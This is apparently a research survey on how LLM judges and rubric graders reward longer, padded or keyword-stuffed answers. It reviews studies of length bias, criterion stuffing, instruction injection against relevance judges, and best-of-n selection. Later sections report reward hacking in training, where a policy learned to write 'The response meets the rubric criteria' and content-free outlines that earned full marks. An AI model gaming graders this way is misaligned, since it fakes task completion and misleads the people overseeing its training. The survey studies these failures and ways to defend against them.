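One explanation is that models learned the preference for longer answers from people. Developers commonly train chatbots on pairs of answers in which a person has marked the better one. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, examined 14 widely used datasets of such pairs and found that the chosen answers were generally longer than the rejected ones. They also tested ten reward models, which are trained on such data to score answers, and all ten scored detailed answers highest and concise ones lowest. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes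 a learned shortcut in which a reward model scores longer answers higher even when the extra text doesn't help.

People lean towards longer answers in ordinary comparisons. For *PARIKSHA*, Watts, Gumma and colleagues (2024) had three people and GPT-4-32K judge each of 21,690 pairs of answers in ten Indian languages. Both the people and the model slightly favored the longer answer, the people a little more so. When the answers differed by 40 to 100 words, GPT-4 chose the longer one about 60% of the time. The preference weakened when the difference exceeded 100 words, possibly because very long answers in these languages often contained gibberish.

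This appears to conflict with the result of Bharadwaj and colleagues, whose judges disagreed with people on length, but the difference probably comes from the kinds of answers being compared. Among ordinary answers, the longer one often contains more useful content, so choosing it is often right. When a rewrite adds words but little useful content, people have less reason to prefer the longer version, while a model that has learned to associate length with quality may still choose it. Developers of commercial judges do not publish most of their training data, so the evidence linking training data to judges' behavior comes mainly from open reward models.

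Hu and colleagues offer a different account, in which judges respond to information rather than to length. They split the quality of an answer into two parts. Desirability covers properties such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, which do not depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimate with conditional entropy, a statistical measure of how much varied content a text carries given the question. They propose that the quality a judge perceives is proportional to the sum of the two:

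$$Q(z \mid x) \propto D(z \mid x) + H(z \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the question, $z$ the answer, $D$ its desirability and $H$ its information mass. Copying a paragraph adds length but no information, so it should not help.

One test used the 805 questions of AlpacaEval, a benchmark that reports how often a judge prefers a model's answer to a reference answer. GPT-4 Preview (the November 2023 version) wrote the reference answers and served as judge. When GPT-4's own answer appeared three times in a row, its win rate fell below the 50% that an equally good answer would get. Long answers filled with broad, unrelated details also fell well below 50%. Detailed answers won 65.8% of comparisons and concise ones 16.0%.

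Human raters gave similar results, with win rates of 61.6% for the detailed answers and 10.8% for the concise ones. They penalized the concise answers slightly more than GPT-4 did. When answers differ in content, as these do, much of the preference for length looks like a reasonable preference for more information.

When answers were written to fixed lengths, GPT-4's win rate rose from 20.7% at an average of 146 words to 71.2% at 708 words, then fell to 67.0% at 913 words, although the entropy was still rising. Hu and colleagues attribute the decline to lower desirability, since very long answers become less consistent. That is plausible, but any drop in the win rate that information mass can't explain can be attributed to desirability, so the theory is hard to refute unless someone measures desirability separately.

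A longer answer can also add real information that people don't want. In one of their examples, which asks whether a tweet is offensive, GPT-4 preferred an answer of more than 500 words, while people preferred a much shorter one because the question was simple. Information mass also doesn't easily explain the repetitive list result, where Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 rewarded items that had only been reworded.

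Those cases fit better with the idea that judges use length as a sign of completeness. A list of ten items looks more thorough than a list of five, and an elaborated answer more thorough than a plain one. Text about another subject doesn't create that impression, and an exact copy is easy to recognize. This would explain why GPT-4 rejected both while several newer judges favored elaboration, although no experiment here tests the idea directly. The idea is also compatible with learning from human choices, since a model could learn this association from data in which length and completeness usually go together.

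### What a pairwise result predicts for a checklist grader

In a pairwise comparison, even a slight preference can decide the result. If Llama never called a tie, its +0.44 would mean it chose the longer answer in 72 of 100 pairs. The same model might still give both answers identical scores on a ten-item rubric in all 100 cases, because a slight preference may not change whether it marks a criterion as met. A win rate therefore can't be converted into a number of rubric points.

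A good pairwise result doesn't show that a model is a reliable rubric grader either. Pairwise judging only compares two answers, so it can't reveal that a judge is too generous to both. In a rubric grader, that generosity gives answers credit they don't deserve. Watts and colleagues also had GPT-4-32K rate answers one at a time for language, task quality and invented content. It typically gave higher marks than people did, and its chance-corrected agreement with them was 0.31, compared with 0.49 in pairwise comparisons.

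Even the direction of the bias can depend on the format. Saito and colleagues cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues (2023) in which GPT-4 preferred shorter summaries when judging faithfulness and coverage. The preference was strong only when it graded summaries individually. This result and GPT-4o's shift under Soumik's other prompts are further reasons to test a grader with the prompt and format it will use.

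Pairwise results are more useful for choosing which padding to try on a checklist grader and which criteria to watch. Reworded repetition and on-topic elaboration have fooled judges that could recognize an exact copy or a more complete answer, so they deserve more testing than off-topic text. Elaboration seems more likely to earn false credit on "explains the mechanism thoroughly", which a grader may judge by an impression of completeness, than on "states that vitamin K counteracts warfarin", where the grader only has to find one claim.

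## Padding and criterion checklists

On a checklist, padding can change the score only by changing the grader's verdict on some criterion, and a correct grader has little reason to change a verdict because of padding.

### Why the score should stay the same

Padding adds nothing that a presence-based criterion requires, so unmet criteria of this kind stay unmet. The original sentences are still there, so met criteria stay met. An absence-based criterion such as "contains no medical error" also keeps its status, provided the padding is accurate. Both versions therefore get the same verdict on every criterion and the same score, whatever the weights and however long the padding.

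A rubric penalizes padding only if it has a criterion on relevance or brevity, and such criteria are easily dropped. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025), two physicians reviewed the rubrics of 200 HealthBench cases and kept only criteria with a clinically meaningful pass-or-fail boundary. They discarded style criteria such as conciseness as subjective, which left eight cases with no criteria. The rubrics for the other 192 give a grader little basis for marking down a padded answer.

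### How the score can still move

A longer answer gives a grader more chances to make mistakes. The grader may overlook a fact among thirty sentences that would be easy to find among three, which lowers the score. Filler may also lead the grader to credit a claim that the answer never makes. In the warfarin example, a general remark about healthy eating might earn credit for the missing advice about changes of diet.

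Graders can also mistake length for the thoroughness that a vague criterion requires. *ExecRubrics* (2026), a paper on rubrics that use executable tools, cites a 1997 study by Popham for the claim that vague criteria can lead raters to interpret a rubric inconsistently or fall back on holistic impressions. The judge in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* usually kept its verdict when the criterion was changed to mean the opposite, so it was evidently relying on something other than the criterion.

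These errors pull in opposite directions, and the net effect depends on how good the answer is. Take a rubric with only positive criteria, and let $s$ be the share of the weight that the answer truly earns. If padding raises the chance of crediting an unmet criterion by $a$ and the chance of missing a met one by $b$, the expected change in score is

$$E[\Delta R] = a(1-s) - bs$$

Suppose $a$ is 0.06 and $b$ is 0.02. If an answer earns 30% of the weight before padding, padding raises its score by 0.036 on average. At 90%, padding lowers the score by an average of 0.012, and at 75% the two errors cancel. A tester could therefore conclude that this grader punishes padding or rewards it, depending on whether they padded only strong answers or only weak ones.

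### What happens when researchers edit the answers

In *RubricRobustness* (2026), Sharma, Kenstler and Liu damaged answers that graders had already scored, taken from HealthBench and from WildBench, which covers general questions. They reversed the meaning of sentences, deleted parts of the answer at random, or added irrelevant text. Reversing the meaning lowered scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Scores responded much less to irrelevant text. The score often fell by 25% only after more than 35% of the sentences had been perturbed.

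These figures are hard to put on one scale. If a slope of −0.38 means that the score would fall by 0.38 once every sentence was reversed, a fall of 0.25 would require reversing about 66% of the sentences on HealthBench and about 45% on WildBench. Both estimates are consistent with "over 35%", which is only a lower limit, but the figures don't show how much weaker the response to irrelevant text was.

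The lay summary of *RubricRobustness* treats the weak response to irrelevant text as a failure, because a trustworthy grader should lower its score whenever an answer is damaged. The failure is a missing penalty rather than inflation, since irrelevant text reportedly lowered scores, though only slowly, and the results show no sign that padding earned any points.

The grader may not be at fault for the missing penalty, either. Reversing a sentence can lose an answer points on two criteria. If the warfarin answer claimed that vitamin K strengthens the drug, it would lose the 5 points for stating the counteraction and the 4 for containing no medical error, so its score would fall from 9/14 to 0. Adding a sentence about vitamins in general would leave the score at 9/14. Even a perfect grader using that rubric would therefore produce much the same pattern, with a steep fall for reversed sentences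 and none for filler. Sharma and colleagues recommend their method for validating what a rubric covers, and poor coverage could explain their result without any grader error. A tester could check this by repeating the edit only on rubrics with a criterion on relevance or brevity.

The drop in scores from irrelevant text also needs an explanation. Some HealthBench rubrics mention conciseness, as the two physicians found, and a correct grader would deduct points under those rubrics. But the grader may also have missed useful content among the filler, which would be an error.

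Rubrics can miss false content too. *When Rubrics Fail* (2026) compared original answers on three medical benchmarks with copies into which language models had inserted hallucinations (invented claims). The HealthBench questions in the study had between 2 and 31 criteria. Questions with more criteria had fewer ties between the original and the corrupted answer (a correlation of −0.31), but when the scores differed, the original scored higher less often as the number of criteria grew (−0.22). The study tested falsehoods, so these figures can't be applied to padding, but they are a reason not to assume that a longer checklist is more reliable.

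In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan tested the bluntest kind of padding by repeating each of their 545 student responses in full. The average length rose from 54 to 107 words, and the mean score fell from 3.11 to 2.82 on a five-point scale, a drop of 0.24 standard deviations (95% interval 0.16 to 0.33). Ravindran and Choi had earlier made the same edit with an older kind of scoring model, and scores rose by 0.93 on a six-point scale.

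That is a large improvement, but Walsh and Ivan's system isn't a plain checklist. A language model picks out features of the response, and a regression fitted to human ratings turns them into a score. Such a system can mark down a repetitive answer even if no criterion mentions repetition, so the fall is weak evidence about a grader that only checks criteria.

Their data also suggest that an addition can help weak answers more than strong ones. The stock sentence promising a respectful approach, which did add some content, narrowed the standard deviation of the scores from 1.17 to 1.02, probably because it raised the scores of weak responses more than those of strong ones, which had less room to rise. The two additions that left the mean unchanged narrowed it only to 1.15 and 1.14.

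### Why a correlation cannot replace an edit

Correlating length with score over existing answers can give misleading results, as Lin (2026) shows in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, though it takes less work than making and checking edits.

Lin took 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, in subjects from chemistry to civics. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 each answered them at low, medium and high reasoning effort, which made six sets of answers. Lin added a set of official answers and an empty set as controls. The same six configurations then each graded every set three times against a rubric, which included the official answer where the examiners publish one, for a total of 3,456 verdicts. The judges gave the empty set zero every time and the official answers 99% of the marks on average. Stronger judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, gave nearly the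 same scores as the cheaper ones.

Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to score higher. The median rank correlation between length and score was between +0.60 and +0.74 for each of the six judges. The models' average scores did not follow length, however, so the correlation may not reflect a strong verbosity bias. Claude's answers were about 2.3 times as long as Luna's (roughly 520 characters against 230), but the two models averaged almost the same score, 0.875 for Claude and 0.868 for Luna. Luna's average rose from 0.790 to 0.934 with more reasoning effort, while its answers stayed about the same length. At high effort, Luna beat Claude by 0.055 with less than half the characters.

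Lin's explanation is that answers that cover more of the criteria are usually both longer and better. Length therefore correlates with score within a question, but using more words for each point does not raise the score. Lin calls this an aggregation reversal, better known as Simpson's paradox, in which a relation that holds within groups disappears or reverses when the groups are combined.

An invented question with three equally weighted criteria shows how this can happen. Two writers each submit three answers, and the grader makes no mistakes.

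| Criteria met | Length, terse writer | Length, wordy writer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 characters | 230 characters |
| 2 | 200 characters | 460 characters |
| 3 | 300 characters | 690 characters |

Over the six answers, the rank correlation between length and score is 0.72, about as high as Lin's. Yet both writers meet two criteria on average, and one uses 2.3 times as many characters as the other. If 200 characters of filler were added to the terse writer's shortest answer, it would be as long as that writer's best answer but would still meet only one criterion. We can't tell from the correlation whether a less careful grader would credit the padded answer with one criterion or three, because none of the six answers contains filler.

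Mahmoud and colleagues found that answer length correlated strongly with meeting presence-based criteria and hardly at all with meeting absence-based ones. They do not claim that length caused the higher scores. A perfect grader would produce the same pattern if longer answers contained more of the required facts.

Comparing two writers, as Lin does, is better than relying on the correlation, but the averages could also come out equal if Claude's answers were slightly worse in content and the judges gave a small bonus for length. A human marker might have detected this, but none scored the answers. The correlation and the averages also measure different things, because a rank correlation ignores the size of the differences. A writer who scores 0.05 higher than another on four questions and 0.20 lower on a fifth wins most of the questions but has the same average.

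The study has further limits as evidence about padding. No answer was deliberately padded, and the average score of about 0.87 left the judges little room to give false credit. The answers were also short compared with those of Mahmoud and colleagues' policy, which wrote about 2,000 characters per answer even before training, though a Chinese character carries more information than a Latin letter. Padding would be most natural in the essays, but the six writers' essays scored within 0.04 of one another under every version of the rubric, so we can learn little from them about what the judges reward.

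The official answers may also have protected Lin's judges. Lin had the judges grade twelve of the questions again with parts of the rubric removed. Scores rose by only 0.016 of full marks when the judges had the official answer but not the criteria. They rose by 0.074 when the judges had neither, and the judges agreed with each other much less. Lin didn't test the combination that a HealthBench grader gets, which is a criterion without an official answer. Many HealthBench criteria state the required fact, which may serve the same purpose, but a vague criterion gives the grader much less to check against.

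*PerceptionRubrics* (Wei, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found little or no correlation between the length of a model's image description and its score. The paper's benchmark has 1,038 detailed images, such as charts and screenshots, with about ten criteria for each. For descriptions by Gemini 3.1 Pro, the correlation was −0.079, which was not statistically significant. For Kimi K2.6 it was 0.172, which is unlikely to be chance, but length accounts for only about 3% of the variation in those scores. Wei and colleagues conclude that their rubrics separate verbosity from the result.

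Nobody padded these descriptions either, and the scoring rule may itself weaken the correlation. Each image has about four essential criteria, and a description that fails any of them scores zero. Otherwise the score is the share of the remaining criteria that it meets:

$$S = G \cdot \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i$$

Here $G$ is 1 if the description meets all the essential criteria and 0 otherwise, and $r_i$ is 1 if it meets the $i$-th of the $k$ remaining criteria. A long description that is right about nearly everything but misreads one essential number gets zero, so length and score can't be very closely correlated.

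Under a rule like this, false credit for one essential fact doesn't change the score if the description also misses another, but it can raise the score from 0 to, say, 5/6 if that fact was the only one missing. Counting individual verdicts therefore matters even more on such a benchmark than on one with an ordinary weighted score.

### When the worse answer is longer

Length does the most harm on a leaderboard when it makes a worse answer win. In *Rubrics on Trial*, Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026) tested this with RM-Bench, a set of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better and each has a concise and a detailed version. They always used the concise version of the better answer and paired it with either version of the worse one. A language model wrote a rubric for each question without seeing the answers, and GPT-4.1-mini then checked both answers against every criterion. The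 answer that met more criteria counted as preferred, and a tie counted as half right.

Accuracy generally fell when the worse answer was the detailed one, most sharply on chat and safety questions. The cause could be GPT-4.1-mini giving false credit, or a rubric that favors longer answers even when the grader applies it correctly. One of Yang and colleagues' examples asks which of 21, 27, 29 and 33 is prime. A rubric for this question might have two criteria: the answer selects 29, and it checks the options in at least two separate steps. The sentence "29 is the only option not divisible by 3" settles the question but meets only the first criterion, so it scores 1/2. An answer that checks the options in two steps and chooses wrongly also scores 1/2, and would score higher than the correct one if the rubric had another criterion like the second.

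Yang and colleagues try to filter out such criteria. Their method has a model write the best answer it can that violates a proposed criterion, and drops the criterion if editing the answer to satisfy it doesn't improve the answer. With GPT-4.1-mini still grading, the longer wrong answers reduced accuracy less under these rubrics than under rubrics a model had written in one go. So at least part of the problem was in the criteria, either because longer answers really did meet them or because their wording made it easy to give credit by mistake.

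The detailed answers in RM-Bench contain real elaboration, which can legitimately meet a criterion that asks for it. Testing whether empty text has the same effect would require a third version of each worse answer, made by padding the concise version to the length of the detailed one with filler that people had checked against the rubric.

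## Words taken from the criteria

A written criterion often contains the same words that a good answer would use. An answer with those words can appear to meet the criterion even when the required claim is missing. A pairwise judge without a rubric has no criteria for an answer to copy. A tester can use words from a criterion to target particular rubric points, whereas padding earns false credit more or less by accident.

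### Three degrees of stuffing

*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) includes part of a real rubric for the question of how the pH of water depends on temperature. One criterion, worth 9 points, is that the response "mentions that" the auto-ionization of water (the splitting of its molecules into ions) is endothermic, or absorbs heat. Because the reaction absorbs heat, warmer water contains more ions and has a lower pH. The three invented lines below use the criterion's vocabulary without meeting it.

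| Degree | Example line | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated terms | "Key terms: auto-ionization, heat, endothermic, exothermic." | Any statement at all |
| Right topic, no claim | "The auto-ionization of water and the heat involved are central to this question." | Whether the process absorbs or releases heat |
| Criterion restatement | "This answer correctly explains how auto-ionization and heat are related." | The explanation |

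The first line includes "exothermic" so that the list can't be read as a claim that auto-ionization is endothermic. If the list contained only "auto-ionization" and "endothermic", a generous reader could find that claim in it, and it would be hard to say the grader was wrong to give credit.

A grader makes a different mistake in crediting each line. It matches words in the first, mistakes a topic for a claim in the second, and accepts the answer's description of itself in the third. A criterion restatement can also be general. "This response is complete and correct" needs no term from the rubric, so a model in training can produce it without seeing the criteria.

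Recent graders make the second mistake even when nobody has stuffed the answer. Peng and colleagues examined leading models' wrong verdicts and found two main kinds of error. In one, called partial satisfaction, the grader accepts fragmentary evidence as meeting the whole criterion. In the other, it adds requirements that the criterion doesn't contain. The same model can make both errors. GPT-5.4 often accepted partial reasoning or near-matches in research reports, but on coding logs it tended to turn optional conditions into requirements. Still, the best grader of research reports, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 94.7% in balanced accuracy, about the same as the human annotators.

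### When a mention is enough

Some criteria require only a mention, so a grader is correct to credit one. The pH criterion, for example, consists of "mentions that" followed by the whole claim. An answer earns the 9 points with one clause stating that auto-ionization absorbs heat, even if it never connects this to pH.

A criterion is even easier to meet when it requires only a mention of something rather than a fact. Wang and colleagues also print criteria from ResearchQA, a set of scholarly questions. One of the questions is about pseudo-labels, which are labels that a model generates for use in training. A criterion for it gives 10 points for mentioning the end-to-end training of specialized models with "techniques to manage noise in pseudo-labels". Someone who understood none of this could meet the criterion by writing "One option is" and then copying the phrase.

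"Discusses" is harder to judge because it sets no clear minimum. Another criterion in the same rubric requires the response to discuss the role of unsupervised fine-tuning in improving object localization. The sentence "Unsupervised fine-tuning plays an important role in improving object localization" repeats nearly every word without saying what the role is. A strict reader would refuse the points, but careful people could disagree.

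An example introduced by "such as" in a criterion can give away an answer. A third criterion asks for examples of how pseudo-labels are used, "such as training prediction heads for foreground segmentation". As in Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions, a response need not include every listed example, so there is good reason to credit an answer that copies the one given.

If the original aim was to check understanding, the rubric is at fault in these cases. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) includes a prompt for making defective criteria on purpose. One kind of defect replaces the real requirement with something easy to inflate, such as "mentioning a term rather than being correct about it". Even a perfect grader applying that criterion would reward answers that mention the term but get it wrong.

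*Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (2025) presents rubrics more favorably, as a defense against keyword spam. One of its examples asks for a company description of under 50 words that uses "innovation" at least three times. A rule that only counts the word would pass an answer that repeats it while describing a collapsing business. A rubric can also require coherence and useful information, so the spam would lose points. This defense depends on the rubric containing such criteria and the grader applying them well. It is weaker when nearly all the weight is on whether the answer contains particular things, as in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues examined.

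### Short-answer graders

People tried to fool automatic graders before anyone used large language models to grade. Deng and colleagues explain that earlier systems for grading short answers relied on hand-designed features or on fine-tuning smaller models such as BERT, and that they needed hundreds of marked examples for every new question to reach high accuracy. *GradingAttack* (2026), a paper on attacks against newer graders, cites several studies of how to fool the older ones, including *Fooling automatic short answer grading systems* and *Cheating automatic short answer grading with the adversarial usage of adjectives and adverbs*. Ravindran and Choi's test, which got a large gain by repeating each response in full, was another of these earlier attempts.

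A large language model can grade without examples but can still be too generous. When Deng and colleagues had Qwen 2.5-72B grade science answers on a five-way scale, it often marked answers as partially correct when people had labeled them irrelevant. It rejected most of the fixed attack strings, some of which merely claimed that the answer was good, but it occasionally treated such a claim as a student's comment on their own work and gave partial credit.

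### Inserting a query into irrelevant text

The most direct experiment on inserted words comes from search, where keyword stuffing is an old problem. In *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, Alaofi, Thomas and colleagues had nine models label passages for their relevance to a query, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant). This resembles rubric grading, because in both tasks the model checks a longer text against a short one that supplies the words to insert. But a criterion often states the required fact, whereas a query usually asks for information, so repeating the query doesn't answer it.

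The first sign of a problem appeared in ordinary labels. The table shows the average share of the query's words found in passages that a model correctly rejected and in passages that it wrongly called relevant.

| Model | Correctly rejected | Wrongly called relevant |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 81% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 80% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 68% | 78% |
| Llama 3 70B | 68% | 78% |
| Command-R+ | 66% | 75% |
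| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 68% | 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 68% | 76% |
| Command-R | 64% | 74% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 70% | 75% |

All nine models show the same pattern, but this doesn't prove that the words caused the errors. Passages that share more words with the query are probably also closer to its subject, which is a good reason for them to be harder to reject.

The researchers therefore inserted query words into passages themselves. They used a passage of 100 random words for each of 53 queries, as well as real passages that both the model and human assessors had judged irrelevant, usually 50 for each combination of model and prompt. With the simplest of three prompts, GPT-4 labeled about 14 of the 53 random passages (26%) perfectly relevant once they contained the full query. With so few passages, the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 16% to 40%, but even 16% would be alarming for meaningless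 text. GPT-4 made this error less often when the query's words were scattered separately, and less often with the other two prompts.

GPT-4 gave more wrong labels to the real passages, though usually only a 1. These errors are easier to excuse because the scale defines 1 as a passage that seems related to the query but does not answer it, which fairly describes a readable passage with the query in the middle.

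Most of the models were susceptible to some degree, but GPT-4o resisted well, especially when the passages were random. GPT-4o shows the same association as GPT-4 in the table, so a tester who looked only at ordinary labels would have expected the two models to be about equally easy to fool.

The researchers also tried random passages of 200 and 400 words, still inserting the query only once. Diluting the query had no consistent effect, except that GPT-4 made more errors in longer passages. A test should therefore report how many terms it inserts, because their share of the text may matter little. Combinations of model and prompt that agreed better with human labels tended to make smaller errors under stuffing, but the correlation of −0.68 accounts for less than half of the variation. The simplest prompt did well on agreement and was also more vulnerable to stuffing, so a good score on ordinary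 material is only weak evidence that a grader will resist it.

The study also tests criterion restatement, which Alaofi and colleagues call instruction injection. They placed a sentence before each passage saying that the passage was dedicated to the query and contained the exact answer. This repeats the scale's definition of a 3 rather than giving an instruction. All the larger models except Command-R+ still gave every random passage a 0 and made only small errors on the real passages. In this study, at least, an empty claim was less effective than the words of the query. But a claim of perfection is easy to dismiss when random words follow it, and these models date from 2023 and 2024.

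### Fitting poor answers to a rubric

*Curse of Knowledge*, by Li, Wang and colleagues, comes closer to rubric grading. The study uses 1,056 pairs of answers to 12 kinds of task, with one answer in each pair known to be better. GPT-4o-mini edited the worse answer to fit a rubric superficially while keeping its faults. Six judges then scored the answers on a numerical scale, with and without the rubric. A judge counted as preferring the better answer only if it scored that answer more than half a point higher. The table gives accuracy in percent.

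| Judge | Original, no rubric | Original, rubric | Edited, no rubric | Edited, rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 67.1 | 66.9 | 65.0 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.2 | 69.8 | 67.2 | 66.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.5 | 70.8 | 63.6 | 63.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 68.6 | 70.3 | 68.7 | 66.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3 | 72.7 | 71.5 | 69.3 |
| o4-mini | 73.6 | 74.2 | 71.3 | 71.1 |

Showing judges the rubric raised their accuracy on the original answers by about 1 point on average and lowered it on the edited ones by about the same amount. The editing lowered accuracy by 3.9 points when judges saw the rubric and by 1.9 points when they did not. About half of the drop therefore came from changes that would impress a judge even without the rubric, such as academic vocabulary and extra transitions. The other 2 points are a better estimate of the effect of matching the rubric. This effect is small, and for several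 individual judges it could be chance.

The edits borrowed words from the criteria, but they also added filler, hedges and a few trivial facts. The rubrics listed broad qualities such as completeness and clarity, each with a percentage weight, and the judges gave scores rather than met-or-unmet verdicts. Such edits should have less influence on how judges grade a criterion that names one specific fact.

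A second part of the study supports that expectation for only some judges. In creative writing, where the rubric was holistic, GPT-4o-mini's score rose by at least half a point for 15% of answers edited to target the rubric and 4% of unedited ones. In role-playing, where the rubric deducted points for specific faults, its score passed a similar threshold for 16% of edited answers and 15% of unedited ones. Li and colleagues attribute the smaller difference to the more precise scoring method. But the method did not help two models built for extended reasoning. In role-playing, QwQ-32B's rate was 15% for unedited answers and 30% for edited ones, and DeepSeek-R1's rose from 13% to 25%.

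A stuffed answer may receive some of its credit for reasons unrelated to the stuffing. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues trained a classifier that predicted a small judge's verdicts better than chance from the text of the criteria alone. Some of this is expected, since answers meet easy criteria more often than hard ones. Their next test rules out that explanation by using a language model to write two answers for each of 493 HealthBench criteria, one meant to meet the criterion and one meant to violate it. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, changed its verdict as it should have in only 37.7% of the pairs.

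The researchers do not attribute the classifier's success to keywords. But the paired answers share a topic, so a judge that gave credit for the topic would fail in this way, and so would a judge that barely used the answer. A keyword-stuffing experiment could separate these two explanations if it also counted false credits in the unedited answers.

### Claims in place of a derivation

In all of these experiments, a researcher chose the words, but Wang and colleagues found that a model can also learn to restate criteria during training. They compared two ways to prepare a small student model for reinforcement learning with rubric rewards. In both, a larger teacher model was given the rubric and the student was not. In supervised fine-tuning, the student learned to reproduce the teacher's finished answers. In on-policy distillation, the student wrote its own answers and learned to match the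 teacher's probabilities for each next token.

Both versions then went through reinforcement learning on science questions, with Qwen3-32B as the grader. It received all the criteria in one call and returned only true or false for each.

The model that began with fine-tuning increasingly wrote about its answers instead of answering. One task was to derive a Boltzmann distribution (the probabilities of a physical system's states) with a limit on how close together particles may be. The response stated that the derivation was present, that each section was clearly labeled and that the answer was at least 7,000 words long. It ended with "The response meets the rubric criteria", and the grader gave it a perfect 1.0. The model prepared by distillation wrote out formulas for the same task and scored 0.648. The claim about length was a warning sign, because 7,000 English words would normally exceed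 the 8,192 tokens that the grader could take in by default.

To measure how common this was, the researchers searched for phrases that mentioned the rubric or praised the response's own correctness, structure or length. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the search flagged 3,082 of 4,096 responses (75.2%) from the model that began with fine-tuning and 1.7% of the other model's responses.

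They then had the same grader mark the flagged responses again. This time they told it not to give credit just because a response claimed to be correct or compliant, and to quote supporting text for every content criterion it marked as met. A further check removed the credit for a criterion if the quotation was missing, was only a heading or only asked for an answer.

| Stage | Mean score, all 4,096 responses |
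|---|---|
| Original grading | 0.830 |
| New instructions | 0.422 |
| After the check of quotations | 0.404 |

Unflagged responses kept their original scores, so the flagged ones must have lost about 0.57 each on average. Almost all of the fall came from the new instructions, and checking the quotations added little. The researchers introduced the warning and the demand for quotations together, so we can't tell which of them lowered the scores. But the grader could evidently recognize most of the empty claims once its instructions changed.

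These figures don't show how accurate the second grading was, since no person labeled the responses. Only 1.7% of the other model's responses went through the second grading, so its mean score could not have fallen by more than 0.017. Its small drop, from 0.894 to 0.889, therefore doesn't show that the new instructions don't lower the scores of honest answers. The second grading also missed some empty claims, since a response that made one without using any of the listed phrases kept all its points.

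Scores from a different grader also suggest a smaller problem. On 500 held-out science questions, GPT-4o-mini gave the larger fine-tuned student 0.815 after reinforcement learning and its distilled counterpart 0.829, although its instructions also warned against empty claims and required quotations. However, those instructions said to withdraw credit only when it was highly confident that the response had used a shortcut in place of content, and these answers may come from a different stage of training than those whose score fell to 0.404. That fall is therefore good evidence that false credit was widespread in those training responses, but weaker evidence of exactly how much there was.

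Wang and colleagues suggest that the habit began with the teacher, which was told to maximize the rubric score without mentioning the rubric. Its answers may still have included remarks about their own completeness alongside real content. The student could have learned to make such remarks, and reinforcement learning would then have strengthened the habit because the remarks earned points. By step 600, all eight responses received full marks for 41.2% of questions, so on those questions the rubric score no longer rewarded a real derivation more than a claim of one.

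Changing the teacher's instructions did not solve the problem. In another run, the teacher was given the rubric and asked for a complete answer, with no mention of maximizing the score. The student's answers then drifted towards outlines. When asked why solid-state drives don't need defragmentation, it wrote instructions to discuss the performance implications and provide a quantitative example, and the grader awarded all 30 points. This is the second degree of stuffing, in which an answer names the right topics but makes no claims about them.

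The researchers flagged responses with at least five bullet points that began with words like "Discuss" or "Provide". By step 896, these made up 42.6% of responses. Regrading with a demand for evidence lowered the mean score from 0.677 to 0.362. The flagging rule can also catch legitimate advice, so the share flagged is not a rate of cheating.

### What nobody appears to have measured

A search of preprints up to October 2026 found no test in which rubric terms were added to answers in controlled amounts and current checklist graders scored the results. Such a test may exist. The evidence above comes from relevance labels, numerical scores and a model in training, and none of it gives a rate of false credit per added term.

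Several projects come close to testing how a criterion's own words affect a grader. *PReMISE* (2026) classifies whole answers as genuine or as exploiting a rubric, using warning signs such as academic jargon in reply to a casual question. Exploiting answers differ from genuine ones in many ways at once, so the effect of the criterion's words cannot be isolated. *Rubricon* (2026) has a model write the weakest plausible answer that still meets every criterion. This exposes gaps in the rubric, but a stuffing test needs answers that fail the criteria. *Judge Reliability Harness* (2026) rewrites an answer so that it violates the rubric but keeps its topic and structure. This resembles the second degree of stuffing, but the amount of stuffing does not vary.

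Designers of graders already guard against this problem in their prompts. The grading prompt in *RubricArmor* (2026) tells the model to judge the actual answer "rather than claims of compliance", and the templates in *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* warn against keyword matching. It is unclear how much these warnings help against stuffed answers, and stricter instructions can make some graders less accurate. Peng and colleagues tested six models on a sample of ordinary coding logs, using a prompt that required explicit and complete satisfaction of the criterion. Accuracy rose by 11.8 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 8.5 points for GPT-OSS-120B, but fell by 9.2 points for Kimi K2.6, which had been the most accurate of the six.

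## What training against such a grader produces

Training can make a grader's rare mistakes common. One widely used method, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples several answers to each prompt, scores them and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. An answer that the grader wrongly gives credit is more likely to score above the average, so the policy learns to write more answers like it.

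### Picking the best of n answers

The effect appears even without training, if someone draws $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Suppose a share $h$ of the policy's answers to a prompt reach the top score honestly, a share $f$ reach it through false credit, and a random draw settles ties. The chance of keeping a falsely credited answer is

$$P_n = \frac{f}{h+f}\left(1-(1-h-f)^n\right)$$

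This follows from a more general formula in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026). The table sets $f$ at 2% for two invented prompts.

| Answers drawn | Easier prompt, $h$ = 10% | Harder prompt, $h$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| 4 | 6.7% | 7.6% |
| 16 | 14.5% | 25.7% |
| 64 | 16.7% | 57.2% |
| No limit | 16.7% | 66.7% |

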